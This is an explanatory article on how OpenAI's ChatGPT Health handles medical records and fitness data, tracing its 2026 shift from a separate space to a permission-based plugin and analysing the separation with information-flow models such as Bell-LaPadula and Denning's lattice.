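# Privacy and data separation in OpenAI's ChatGPT Health

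## What ChatGPT Health is and how medical records reach it

ChatGPT Health is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer chatbot, that lets people connect their medical records and fitness data and ask questions about them. Someone who has connected a hospital account can ask how their cholesterol has changed over three years, what a discharge summary means or what to raise at the next appointment. ChatGPT then draws on the record itself rather than on what the person remembers to type. OpenAI says the feature is meant to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

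OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT, with its own chats, files and memories. Ordinary chats could not access that space, and OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models (the large general models behind ChatGPT) on the space's contents. On 23 July, the company replaced this design with "Health in ChatGPT", in which the same data can inform any conversation if the user permits it. OpenAI then made two less publicized changes, announcing the first in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and making the second by revising its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026).

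| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 7 January | ChatGPT Health opens to a small group of early users as a separate space |
| 23 July | Health in ChatGPT launches to US users, and connected data can inform any chat, with permission |
| 14 September | New connections default to "Allow low-risk actions", which ends the request for permission before each ordinary use |
| 19 November | The revised notice allows OpenAI to improve its models with chats that refer to connected data, depending on a user setting |

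Any statement about the product's privacy therefore needs a date. Goldman's Fortune article, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), correctly reported that OpenAI excluded health conversations from training by default, but that was no longer true by late November.

### Who uses it, and where

People were asking ChatGPT about their health long before it could read hospital records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reports that over 230 million people worldwide did so each week, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) puts the figure at more than 300 million. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they cover health questions asked anywhere in ChatGPT. Neither announcement gives the number of people who have connected a medical record, which would matter most for privacy.

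In January, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users from a waitlist. Users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans were eligible, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI didn't explain the exclusion in its announcement, but Europe's stricter law on health data is a likely reason. Medical records worked only in the United States, so an early user in Canada could have used the separate space, Apple Health and uploaded files, but could not have connected hospital records.

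In July OpenAI began opening Health to logged-in adults across the United States, with no waitlist, but narrowed access by limiting the release to that country. The whole feature is still limited to the US as of early December 2026, according to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. The July release ran on the web and on iPhones. OpenAI has since added Android, the ChatGPT desktop app and "dots", the always-on agents it began offering to some paying subscribers in September.

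OpenAI has also lowered the age limit. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the help page for the January design, set a minimum age of 18 for medical records, and the July launch was for users "18 and older". OpenAI opened Health to teenagers some time between that launch and the November revision. An autumn version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* already tells parents that they can turn Health off for a linked teen account, meaning one joined to their own. A linked teenager has access unless the parent does this. If the parent turns Health off, OpenAI disconnects it and deletes the synced data but keeps the teenager's existing chats. Unlinking the accounts lifts the restriction, and OpenAI says the teenager can then use Health "if you're otherwise eligible", which suggests that a teenager with no linked parent can use it too.

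### From the hospital to the chatbot

Take a cholesterol test at an American hospital. The result goes into the hospital's electronic health record, the software that holds its patients' charts. Two large makers of such software are Epic and Oracle Health, and OpenAI's executives named both as supported at a July briefing that Fierce Healthcare covered in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The patient normally sees the result through a patient portal, a website or app with its own login; Epic's is called MyChart. (OpenAI also has an Epic plugin, but that one is for clinicians. As OpenAI explains in *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, it links an approved organisation's workspace to that organisation's own Epic system.)

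To bring the result into ChatGPT, the patient opens the Health tab, chooses to add an account and searches for the hospital by name. ChatGPT may also suggest connecting a provider during a conversation, for instance when someone asks about a recent visit to One Medical, a primary-care chain, but hasn't connected it.

The hospital's patient portal supplies the next screens. Cleveland Clinic's *How to allow a third-party app to access your health record*, a general guide for MyChart users that predates ChatGPT Health, sets out the usual sequence. The app sends the patient to the portal's login page to sign in. The patient may then see a page about how the app's developer makes money, whether the app passes data to others and whether the patient can delete what it collects. The patient ticks a box to confirm having read this and clicks "Allow Access". The hospital is passing on answers that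 the developer gave, and vouched for, in a questionnaire, and the guide shows an example of an app whose developer never completed it. This is a weak basis for informed consent, though the patient can also read OpenAI's own notice.

Many parents and carers can open someone else's chart from their own portal login, and the guide has them choose which person's record to link. OpenAI intends the connection only for the user's own records, and suggests a separate account, or a separate project with uploaded files, for anyone else's. DeGraff writes in *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* that users attest to using their own credentials when they connect a portal. This attestation doesn't rule out linking someone else's record, because a mother can sign in as herself and then pick her son's chart.

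Once the patient clicks "Allow Access", the hospital's system sends the data through an interface built on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common format for labelling lab values, prescriptions and diagnoses so that one company's program can read another's records. Paubox (2026), a company that sells secure email to health organisations, traces the transfer to the 21st Century Cures Act, the US federal law behind patients' right to move their electronic records into outside apps. The interfaces that record systems provide under that law carry free-text clinical notes as well as structured data. Once transferred, the copy is no longer covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law that binds the hospital.

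In the January design, b.well, a Baltimore company that specialises in gathering records from many sources, fetched data through the interface on the patient's behalf and prepared it for the chatbot. It probably still does. b.well (2026) says it turns records into "clean, aggregated, AI-optimized inputs", including patient summaries, trends in lab values and vital signs, progress notes and insurance coverage. ChatGPT may therefore read a version of the chart that b.well's software has merged and reformatted, rather than the hospital's original, and mistakes could arise in that processing as well as at the hospital.

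The data then syncs to OpenAI, which takes a few minutes, or longer for a large medical history. OpenAI encrypts all chats and adds further encryption to connected information. The user can review the imported conditions and medications, mark old ones as no longer current, and add family history. These changes affect only the user's Health profile in ChatGPT, not the hospital's records.

The patient in the example wanted help with a cholesterol result, but the connection can bring in "anything that's in your record", as OpenAI warned in January. Qureshi's *Connecting Your Health Records Into ChatGPT* lists imaging reports, diagnoses, immunisations, clinical notes, discharge summaries and care plans. OpenAI's instructions for medical records describe how to choose which accounts to connect, but not how to choose categories within an account. Some hospitals withhold especially sensitive kinds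 of information from the interface, as b.well notes, but the hospital makes that decision and the patient may not know of it.

The other is duration, because the login sets up a standing connection that can keep bringing in new results until the access expires or someone removes it. Since July, ChatGPT may also send an unprompted update when new records arrive. If a patient connects a hospital in March to share a cholesterol test, a biopsy report in October may also reach ChatGPT. The patient can disconnect the hospital in ChatGPT's Health tab or on the portal's page of linked apps.

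### Whether b.well is still the intermediary

In January, OpenAI and b.well both announced b.well's role, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records* reported the same arrangement. The attraction was b.well's network, which the company says connects to more than 2.2 million providers and about 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources. OpenAI would otherwise have had to build those connections itself.

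Since July, OpenAI has stopped naming b.well in prominent places, including the launch announcement, the current help page and the November notice, which refers only to "vendors and service providers". In January, OpenAI told users that disconnecting their medical records would delete them from b.well. It now promises to delete them from "OpenAI's systems" within 30 days and does not mention other companies' systems.

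Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed on whether b.well is still its partner. Paubox still called b.well OpenAI's data connectivity partner in the week of the July launch, but it may have been repeating the January news. Six days after the launch, b.well (2026) published a list of companies live on its network that included Google, Samsung and Noom but not OpenAI. The omission proves little, because the list covers only one network, set up under a federal programme, and ends with "and others". OpenAI also bought Torch in January, a startup that combined lab results, medications and recordings of doctor visits, which may have given it some means of doing b.well's work itself.

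b.well probably still fetches the records. A network of that size is hard to replace in six months, and the sign-in steps OpenAI describes have hardly changed. But this is an inference, and users cannot find out from OpenAI's notice which companies hold a copy of their chart.

If b.well does hold a copy, OpenAI's terms and privacy notice mostly determine what it may do with it. In its *Privacy and Security Statement* (2026), in force since 18 February, b.well describes itself as a service provider to its customers, here OpenAI, and says that its customers' terms and privacy notices with their users govern the personal information it handles. Its contracts bar it from collecting, using or sharing that information except as those notices describe or as users have consented. b.well therefore may not sell a ChatGPT user's cholesterol history on its own account. But if OpenAI loosens its notice,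 b.well may be allowed to do more with the data, unless its contract with OpenAI, to which the user is not a party, is stricter.

Within those limits, b.well may use personal information to analyse and improve its services and to produce anonymised and aggregate statistics, so far as the customer's contract allows. It stores client data in the United States and lists Amazon Web Services, Databricks and MongoDB among its infrastructure suppliers. Users exercise rights such as access and deletion through their account with the customer, which for ChatGPT users is OpenAI. According to HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company, b.well cites SOC 2 and HITRUST certification, two kinds of outside assessment of a company's controls. These certifications are evidence of how well b.well guards data, but they don't show what it may do with the data.

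b.well has meanwhile built a second way of collecting records, which could one day alter the first steps of the path. CMS's *b.well Connected Health* (2026), a page from the agency that runs Medicare, describes patients who prove their identity once and then start a search across the network, without touching a portal password. That would spare people a good deal of trouble. It would also remove the moment at which a patient picks one hospital and leaves another out, and a search might turn up a clinic the patient had forgotten or would rather not include. Nothing in CMS's account ties this route to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's current instructions still have users sign in to each provider.

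### Apple Health and Health Connect

Fitness data reaches ChatGPT through the user's phone, without a hospital login. Apple Health on the iPhone and Health Connect on Android collect steps, sleep, heart rate and workouts from the phone's sensors and other apps, and store them on the phone. The user connects one of them from the ChatGPT app, then chooses on the phone's permission screen which categories ChatGPT may read. Someone can share sleep data but withhold heart rate, for example. The medical-records route seems to lack this finer control.

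ChatGPT Health included Apple Health from launch. Health Connect arrived with the Android version in the autumn, and OpenAI's notice of 19 November covers both.

Data from most wearables reaches ChatGPT indirectly. An Oura ring sends its readings to the Oura app, the Oura app shares some of them with Apple Health, and ChatGPT reads them from there. Users can turn each transfer on or off separately, and some data is lost along the way; a maker's proprietary sleep score, for example, may never arrive. In January, OpenAI also let users connect a few outside apps directly to the Health space, including Peloton, MyFitnessPal, Instacart and Weight Watchers. The current list of accounts that users can connect within Health is shorter: the two phone health-data stores, supported US provider portals, One Medical and Function Health, a lab-testing service.

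### Four forms of the same fact

Suppose the cholesterol result was an LDL reading of 162. After a few weeks of ordinary use, ChatGPT can hold that number in four forms, and OpenAI makes different promises about each.

A medical record in ChatGPT Health exists first as connected data, the copy synced from the hospital. OpenAI's notice calls the hospital account a "Connected Health Account", a term that also covers Apple Health and Health Connect. OpenAI makes its strongest promises about this copy. It does not train its foundation models on the data or use it to target ads, and it deletes the data after the user disconnects the source.

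The patient then asks whether 162 is high, and ChatGPT answers that it is and that last year's figure was 140. Both numbers are now part of a conversation that stays in the chat history until the patient deletes it, even if they disconnect the hospital. Since 19 November, OpenAI may also use the conversation to improve its models, depending on the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. OpenAI extends this to "content derived from" the connected data, which seems to include a summary or chart of the readings.

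The conversation can in turn lead to a memory, a fact that ChatGPT keeps to personalise later chats. OpenAI says that it does not create memories directly from synced data, but a conversation that uses the data can lead to them. OpenAI's example is a user who is trying to sleep better because of an early work schedule. A more sensitive fact, such as that the user is trying to lower their cholesterol, could be saved the same way. It would then be a separate item with its own controls, and it would remain after the user removed the hospital account.

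The last form does not come through the connection. Many people download a lab report from the portal as a PDF and upload it to a chat, as they did before ChatGPT Health existed. The PDF contains the same 162, from the same hospital, but it did not sync from a Connected Health Account, so the promises about synced data do not cover it. If the chat uses no connected data, ChatGPT's ordinary settings apply. As a result, between July and November, OpenAI kept a chat about the synced reading out of training whatever the user's settings, while a chat about the uploaded PDF could be used for training if the user had left the training setting on.

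PDFs that early users uploaded to the old Health space, under the January design, were covered by that space's separation. OpenAI has kept such files, along with the old chats, in a "Health Project" whose memories still stay within it. The files do not move into the new Health tab automatically.

Information that a user types into the Health profile, such as a mother's breast cancer in the family-history section, fits none of the four neatly. OpenAI's notice excludes data "synced via Connected Health Accounts" from training, but on a plain reading that does not cover a typed entry. If the user entered it through the form rather than in a chat, it also isn't part of a conversation until ChatGPT uses it in one.

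## The separate space of January 2026 and its one-way flow of context

The January design separated context in only one direction. ChatGPT could use information from main chats (ordinary conversations outside the Health space) when answering a question in Health, but main chats could not draw on anything inside Health. If the separation worked, someone could discuss a diagnosis in Health and then plan a dinner in a main chat without the diagnosis affecting the plan.

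### What OpenAI kept apart

The table combines OpenAI's launch announcement with the help page that OpenAI published for the January design.

| Item | Arrangement in the January design |
|---|---|
| Conversations and files | OpenAI stored them separately, and main chats could not read them |
| Memories | Health had its own, which main chats could not use |
| Medical records and Apple Health | Users could connect them only in Health |
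| Other apps | Off by default; an app already connected in main chats needed permission again |
| Custom instructions | Those written in Health applied only to Health chats |
| Chat history list | Shared, so Health chats appeared in the same list as main chats |
| Account and login | Shared |

Anyone who borrowed a signed-in laptop could find a Health chat in the shared history list and open it, even though the model could not read Health chats from outside the space. OpenAI described no separate lock for Health. It recommended multi-factor authentication for the whole account, which helps against a stranger with a stolen password but does little against a partner using a device that is already signed in. A user who wanted a chat out of sight could archive or delete it. Since 20 October, OpenAI has been rolling out locked chats, which hide selected conversations from history and search until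 the user enters a PIN or unlocks them with the device.

### The rule in formal terms

Computer scientists developed similar rules in the 1970s, largely for military computers that held both secret and unclassified files. Their notation makes the scope of OpenAI's promise easier to see.

Call anything ChatGPT can draw on a store: a past chat, a file, a memory, a connected record. Label every chat and store outside Health L, for low, and every one inside it H, for high, with L below H. If λ(x) is the label of x, the rule is:

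> A chat c may read a store s only if λ(s) ≤ λ(c).

A Health chat can then read everything, while a main chat can read only what is labeled low. OpenAI did not use these terms or publish its implementation, so the labels are an interpretation of its promises and may not match how the software worked.

A rule about reading is not enough on its own. Suppose a Health chat saved "takes HIV medication" to the main account's memory. A main chat could then read that memory legitimately, because the memory would carry a low label. A second rule closes the gap:

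> A chat c may write to a store t only if λ(c) ≤ λ(t).

OpenAI also promised this, saying that memories created in Health were not accessible from the main account. Under both rules, information can pass from store s through chat c into store t only if λ(s) ≤ λ(c) ≤ λ(t). A lab result therefore can't reach the main memory, because H is higher than L. Adding more chats to the chain doesn't change this, since each step can only keep the label the same or raise it.

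Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began this line of work by modeling computer systems in general and defining "security" and "compromise" precisely. In the Bell-LaPadula model, the reading rule is the simple-security property and the writing rule is the *-property ("star property"). Three years later Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, treated security as a question of which classes of information may flow into which others. Her simplest case has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, and forbids only flows from the first to the second. Sandhu, in the 1993 survey *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, calls this the high-low policy, with confidential information labeled high. Any mixture of high and low information is also labeled high, so a Health answer that combined a lab result with something from a main chat had to stay in Health.

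Denning also sketched a finer scheme for a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each kind has its own label, and medical information may flow only to places cleared for it. ChatGPT Health used one high label for everything in it. As far as OpenAI described the design, a Health chat about a sore knee could draw on an HIV result or an old prescription for antidepressants. Users could write a custom instruction telling ChatGPT to avoid mentioning a sensitive topic, but OpenAI did not claim that this stopped the model from reading the record.

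The rule also protects only secrecy, because errors can still pass from main chats into Health. If a novelist spent a month discussing a diabetic character in main chats, ChatGPT might treat diabetes as relevant background in Health. Sandhu describes Biba's model, which reverses the rule to keep unreliable information out of places where reliability matters. OpenAI described no such barrier around Health, where ChatGPT used main-chat context "when helpful".

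### How the rule handles particular cases

A house move is the easiest case and is close to OpenAI's own example. Someone plans a move from Denver to Phoenix in a main chat, then asks in Health how to keep their asthma under control. The main chat is low and the Health chat is high, so ChatGPT may take the new climate into account. It doesn't have to, because the rule only limits what a chat may read, and what it uses within that limit depends on other settings and the model.

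If a Health chat contains a positive HIV test and the user asks a main chat to suggest a restaurant, the main chat is not allowed to read the test, the Health memories or the connected record, so ChatGPT should answer as it would without the result.

This has to cover more than mentioning HIV. If ChatGPT knew of the result and steered the user away from raw oysters because of a possible weakened immune system, the recommendation would reveal something about the diagnosis. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Her example is a line of code that sets b to zero if a is zero. Anyone who knows that b started at some other value can learn something about a by looking at b, even if b has not changed. An instruction never to mention HIV would not prevent this kind of leak, but a rule that stops main chats from reading Health data does, because a result cannot affect the answers in a chat that never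 receives it. The same rule would hide a shellfish allergy recorded only in Health, the sort of inconvenience that led OpenAI to drop the design.

When someone asked about night sweats in a main chat, ChatGPT might suggest continuing in Health. Raising a label is safe in principle; Sandhu shows that an unclassified program can upgrade an unclassified file to secret without leaking anything downwards. But the user typed the question at the low level, and anything ChatGPT had already drawn from it, such as a memory, would stay there. OpenAI did not explain whether the opening message left the main chat when the user accepted the suggestion. Among people with access to the dedicated space, OpenAI found that over 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it, where the separation did not apply.

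Users can bypass the separation by pasting text, which the rule doesn't prohibit. If a user copies a Health answer about their HIV medication into a main chat to ask for a simpler version, the pasted text is a new copy with a low label, and other main chats may draw on it later. This gap is deliberate in lattice models. Sandhu explains that the *-property applies to programs and not people, because a cleared officer who writes an unclassified memo is trusted to leave the secrets out. Officers are taught what the labels mean, but a ChatGPT user may see two similar chat windows and not realise that text pasted from Health into a main chat loses Health's protections, including January's promise about model training.

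Once a user enabled a third-party app in Health, the app could receive relevant context from the conversation and, with memory on, relevant information from memories. It might also receive the user's IP address, device type, language settings and approximate location. Someone who asked Instacart to turn a kidney-friendly meal plan into a shopping list would give the company reason to suspect a kidney problem. OpenAI required apps to collect only the minimum data they needed and put those in Health through an extra security review. It also promised that disconnecting an app would stop further sharing, but this would not take back data the app had already received.

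Health information may even have been able to return to main chats through a connected app. Flow rules of this kind are transitive, so information that can pass from A to B and from B to C can in effect pass from A to C. Suppose the user had also connected Instacart to their main chats. The Health space sends Instacart the kidney-friendly list, and Instacart saves it in the user's account. A main chat that later asks Instacart about past orders could then get that information without reading a Health store. Whether this could happen depended on what each app stored and returned, and OpenAI's separate permission for Health would not by itself have prevented it.

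OpenAI let users share a Health conversation by link from the web or an iPhone, so a daughter could send her brother a chat about their mother's discharge summary. The separation governed what ChatGPT carried between conversations on its own, so it did not prevent this kind of sharing. OpenAI did not allow group chats in Health, which would have put several people in one conversation that could draw on one person's records.

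ChatGPT's memory mostly carried context in the permitted direction, from the main account into Health. With "Reference saved memories" on, Health could use facts saved in the main account. With "Reference chat history" on, it could also use relevant context from earlier chats. Memories made in Health stayed there. OpenAI described both as settings of the ChatGPT account, so a user who wanted memory in main chats apparently couldn't keep Health from drawing on it. Users didn't need to turn the settings off to stop secrets from leaking out of Health, but they had a reason to do so if they wanted an opinion that wasn't influenced by months of anxious main chats about the same symptom.

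### Encryption, and who can read the data anyway

The one-way rule limited what ChatGPT passed from one of a user's conversations to another. OpenAI's language about encryption makes it easy to confuse this with the separate question of whether OpenAI itself could read the data.

OpenAI encrypts conversations and files across ChatGPT in transit and at rest, which helps protect them from outsiders. Encryption in transit scrambles messages between the user's phone and OpenAI's servers, so whoever runs a café's wifi can't read them. Encryption at rest scrambles the stored copies, so a thief who steals a disk can't read them without the key.

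ChatGPT Health's encryption does not prevent OpenAI from accessing users' data. When someone asks whether an LDL reading of 162 is high, the phone encrypts the question and OpenAI's server decrypts it, because the model needs the unencrypted text. The server also decrypts any stored records needed for the answer. It then encrypts the conversation for storage with a key that OpenAI's systems can use again later. In a private messaging app, only the people talking hold the keys, and the company just carries their messages. With a chatbot, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out, the company is often one of the parties to the conversation. Long-term memory makes full encryption even harder, because the feature requires OpenAI to have continued access to the user's data.

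OpenAI's own plans support this reading. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), published two months before ChatGPT Health launched, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that its long-term roadmap included client-side encryption, in which the user's device encrypts the data. He expected this to help make conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". It would not be needed if the existing encryption already did this. The same post, which objected to a demand for 20 million chats in a copyright case, describes OpenAI stripping personal details from those chats, which it could not do without a readable copy. In January, Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* reported that a subpoena or court order could reach health information in the new product as it could other chats. The notice of 19 November 2026 is consistent with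 this, since it lets OpenAI's vendors access and process the data on the company's instructions.

A company can limit its own access to the user data it processes. For example, Axios notes that Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI queries on Apple's servers without making the data broadly available to Apple. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "very serious" about adding encryption, probably to temporary chats first, but had no timeline. In late November 2026, OpenAI's help page for Health still did not mention client-side encryption.

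At the January launch, OpenAI also promised "purpose-built encryption and isolation" for Health but gave no technical detail. The phrase could describe quite different systems. OpenAI might have kept Health data in a separate database, encrypted with keys available only to the software that ran Health chats. A bug in the main chats' search would then have exposed encrypted text at worst. Or OpenAI might have kept everything in one database, labeled some items "Health" and filtered them out of the main chats. A fault in that filter could then have exposed a diagnosis. Users couldn't have told the two systems apart until something went wrong. The phrase "purpose-built encryption" suggests something closer to the first system but doesn't establish it. In either system, OpenAI's Health software could decrypt the data, because it had to read the data to answer questions.

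In January, OpenAI said extra encryption would keep health conversations "protected and compartmentalized". Since July, it has promised extra encryption only for information connected in Health, and it no longer uses the word "isolation". A conversation that quotes the LDL reading now seems to get the same encryption as any other chat.

### What outsiders could not check

Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, set the standard in The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*. With OpenAI exploring advertising and AI companies competing on personalisation, Crawford said, it was crucial that the separation be "airtight". OpenAI published too little for anyone outside to judge whether it was. Among the things it left open were:

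- whether Health data had its own database and keys, or only a label in a shared one
- which employees and contractors could decrypt it, and what record OpenAI kept when they did
- whether error logs, search indexes or safety-monitoring systems held copies outside the space
- how OpenAI would handle a police request for Health data, and whether it would tell the user, which Crawford also asked

Users could run a crude test by telling a Health chat about an invented kiwi allergy, then asking a dozen main chats for fruit salad recipes. If ChatGPT mentioned the allergy, that would be strong evidence of a leak. A dozen recipes with kiwi would be much weaker evidence that there was no leak, because ChatGPT doesn't use every fact available to it and a fault might appear only in unusual conditions. According to Sandhu's survey, programs can also signal to each other through side effects such as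 how much memory they use, and these "covert channels" are hard to find even for people who can inspect the system. Denning left them out of her model.

No outside researcher or auditor appears to have published a test of the January separation. OpenAI described its own checks of the apps' security, the quality of medical answers and, from July, the safeguards for sharing connected data, which it tested with red-team exercises (staged attacks), but none of these checks concerned the separation. The lack of outside tests isn't evidence that the separation failed. The January design began with a small group of users and lasted under seven months before OpenAI changed it in July, which left researchers little time or access. But users were relying on OpenAI's assurances, and Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned in the same article that the company could change its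 terms at any time.

### The Health Project and project-only memory

Early users still have part of the January design in the Health Project, which holds their old chats and files. OpenAI says the project keeps the "segmented controls" of the earlier experience, but doesn't specify whether context from main chats can still flow into it, as it could in January.

Users without ChatGPT Health can build a rough substitute with a ChatGPT project, which is a folder for related chats and files. Since August 2025, OpenAI has offered a setting for projects called project-only memory. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, chats in a project with this setting can refer to one another but cannot use saved memories or conversations from outside the project, and outside chats cannot refer to them.

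This is stricter than the January rule because it blocks the flow of context in both directions. Sandhu uses the term "isolated classes" for a policy that lets information move within a class but never between classes. The person moving to Phoenix would have to mention the move again inside the project, but the novelist's diabetic character would stay out of the medical advice.

The setting is easy to get wrong because an ordinary project uses default memory. On personal plans, this lets chats inside and outside the project draw on each other, so putting health chats in a project does not by itself separate them. Yana Welinder, an AI executive who used ChatGPT for family health questions, wrote in January that projects had "helped a bit" but that she wanted a dedicated space. Since 14 August 2026, users have been able to switch an existing unshared project to project-only memory, though the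 change may take a few hours. The setting works only if ChatGPT's memory is turned on. Users must switch each project separately, and there is no list of what a project remembers. To stop ChatGPT from using one conversation, the user must delete it or move it out of the project, and a chat moved back to the ordinary history loses the project's isolation.

A link to one chat in a private project shows only that chat, but inviting someone to the project lets them see its chats and files. OpenAI then permanently sets the project to project-only memory.

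Project-only memory also leaves a gap that the January design did not have. It isolates conversations, files and memories, but connected data belongs to the Health plugin, which works across ChatGPT. Even if a patient discussed an HIV result only inside a project with project-only memory, ChatGPT could still read the result from the synced hospital record in a main chat if the plugin's permissions allowed it. To keep a particular document separate, as in the January design, a user would do better to leave the hospital unconnected, download the report from the portal and upload it to the project. The user's model-improvement setting would then determine whether OpenAI could use the report for training, as it does for any uploaded PDF.

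## Permission in place of separation: the design since July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI turned Health into a plugin, a component that connects ChatGPT to an outside account or service. The user's permission replaced the separate space as the main limit on where ChatGPT could use connected data. Less than two months later, OpenAI loosened the default permission.

### How ChatGPT decides to read a record

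ChatGPT uses connected data in a chat when it determines that the data is relevant and the user has allowed it, either through a setting or by approving a prompt. OpenAI gives examples of relevance but no definition. Some examples are medical, such as explaining recent lab results or preparing questions for an appointment. In others, ChatGPT may consider an allergy when suggesting a restaurant, or a recent injury when helping to plan a family weekend. Users therefore can't predict whether ChatGPT will read their record based only on whether their question is about health.

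When a person with a positive HIV test asks an ordinary chat where to have dinner, ChatGPT can now read the test result if their permission covers it. It can then steer them away from raw oysters without giving a reason. This may be good advice, but it may also hint at their HIV status to a colleague looking at the same screen.

If ChatGPT overlooks the record, the user can add "@Health" to a message. OpenAI says only that this makes ChatGPT more likely to use the data. OpenAI describes no command for excluding the data. A user can write "leave my medical records out of this", but that doesn't cut off the model's access to them. A temporary chat comes closer to doing that. Since 27 August, users have been able to choose whether a temporary chat is personalised, and the default kind uses no plugins, which should keep Health out of it. The choice can't be changed once the conversation begins.

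Proactive updates are harder to reconcile with the idea of permission. ChatGPT may message the user about new records or when it detects a trend in Apple Health or Health Connect data. To find a trend, OpenAI's software has to examine the data before the user has asked anything. OpenAI doesn't explain how these updates work for users who want ChatGPT to ask before each use. ChatGPT might request permission to discuss a new result, or it might send these users no updates at all.

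Permission is much less of a problem inside the Health tab. Since 28 September, users have been able to select a chart, metric or record there and get an explanation without typing a question. They choose the data themselves and know ChatGPT is about to read it.

### The four permission levels

Health uses the same permission levels as other plugins. The table applies the general definitions in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* to two things ChatGPT can do with Health.

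| Setting | Reading a lab result | Making a change, such as removing a drug from the Health profile |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks first | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow read actions | No prompt | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | No prompt | No prompt if the change counts as low-risk; otherwise ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | No prompt for supported actions |

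"Always ask" is the only permission level that makes ChatGPT ask the user before reading a record. The other three differ in what ChatGPT may do afterwards, but within Health it can do little, since it cannot change a hospital's records or write to Apple Health. OpenAI labels "Allow all actions" as elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, but includes it in Health's menu.

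OpenAI's instructions for Health describe one permission setting for the whole plugin. Some other plugins allow a different setting for each connected account, but OpenAI doesn't say that Health users can do this for individual hospitals. Someone who would let ChatGPT check their step count at any time, but wants it to ask before opening a psychiatrist's notes, apparently has to choose one rule for both.

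The prompts also don't let users grant permission for just one conversation or subject. In July, ChatGPT asked whether it could use Health once or always. The approval cards OpenAI now describes for plugins can include buttons to decline, allow one action, allow low-risk actions from then on and, in some cases, allow everything from then on. Someone with twenty questions about a sore knee can either approve use of their health record twenty times or stop the prompts for all later chats on any subject.

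According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, changing a permission affects only when ChatGPT asks before using access it already has. Even under the stricter "Always ask" setting, the full chart stays synced to OpenAI until the user disconnects the hospital.

### The change of default in September

At the July launch, ChatGPT asked before each use of connected data unless the user told it to stop asking. On 14 September, OpenAI announced that new Health connections would instead follow the user's global permission setting for plugins. That setting is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it.

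According to OpenAI's release note, once someone has connected their information, ChatGPT can now use it when relevant "without asking for permission each time". It does ask before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the user's data. A new user who keeps the default settings therefore agrees to let ChatGPT read their records once, when they connect the account, and may never see another request about it.

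Because Health follows the global setting, people may apply a permission to their medical records without meaning to. For example, someone tired of approving searches of their Google Drive might set all plugins to "Allow read actions". If they connect a hospital a month later, that setting will also cover their medical records unless they change it. The global setting can also protect people, because anyone who had already set every plugin to "Always ask" will keep getting prompts in Health.

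It is less clear what happened to people who connected before 14 September. OpenAI limited the change to new connections in its release note and in an autumn version of its help page. By late November it had removed the word "new" and the date from the page, which now states only that ChatGPT defaults to the global setting. This may just be tidying up, but anyone who connected in August and counts on being asked has reason to check the setting. People who reconnect might also get the new default. For example, if a parent turns Health off for a teenager and later turns it on again, OpenAI does not restore the old connection, so the teenager's new one would presumably start with that default.

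OpenAI's stated reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use connected data without asking each time. (Its other 70% figure is about where testers held their health conversations.) That choice is good evidence that most users didn't want repeated prompts, but weaker evidence that they had considered that ChatGPT might use an HIV test when suggesting dinner, because the choice appeared while they were waiting for an answer to something else.

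The figure also means that up to 30% of users had not made that choice. Under the July default, the majority could get what they wanted with one tap on a prompt that ChatGPT showed them. Under the September default, people who would rather be asked have to know that the setting exists and find it under Settings, Plugins, Health. An unwanted reading is also worse than an unwanted prompt. A prompt takes a second to dismiss, but a reading can bring a diagnosis into a conversation the user meant to keep free of it, and the user can't undo that.

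### OpenAI's case for dropping the separate space

OpenAI gave its reasons in the July announcement. Set out as an argument, they run roughly as follows:

1. People with access to the separate space held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside it.
2. ChatGPT gives more useful answers in such conversations when it can draw on the person's health information.
3. Users remain in control, because ChatGPT uses the information only with their permission.
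4. So connected data should be available in any chat, with permission.

Only the first premise is supported by a number, and OpenAI published little about how it calculated that number. The announcement omits the number of testers, the weeks the figure covers, and how OpenAI decided that a conversation was health-related. A broad definition would count a request for a low-salt recipe and would raise the share outside the space. The figure also covers everyone with access, which may include people who tried Health once or never connected a record.

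Counting conversations instead of people can also mislead. If nine testers each held three health conversations, all in the separate space, and a tenth held 70 in ordinary chats, then 70 of the 97 conversations, or 72%, would have taken place outside the space, even though nine of the ten testers used it as OpenAI intended. Nothing suggests that the real data looked like this, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

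Some of what is known about the test helps OpenAI. The testers came from a waitlist, and people who sign up early for a health feature are probably keener on it than the average user. If even they did most of their asking elsewhere, the general public would likely have used the space less. Many testers evidently ignored ChatGPT's suggestions to continue in Health, which MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) also reported. (Unless OpenAI counted a conversation that started in an ordinary chat and then moved as one outside and one inside, which would inflate the figure.)

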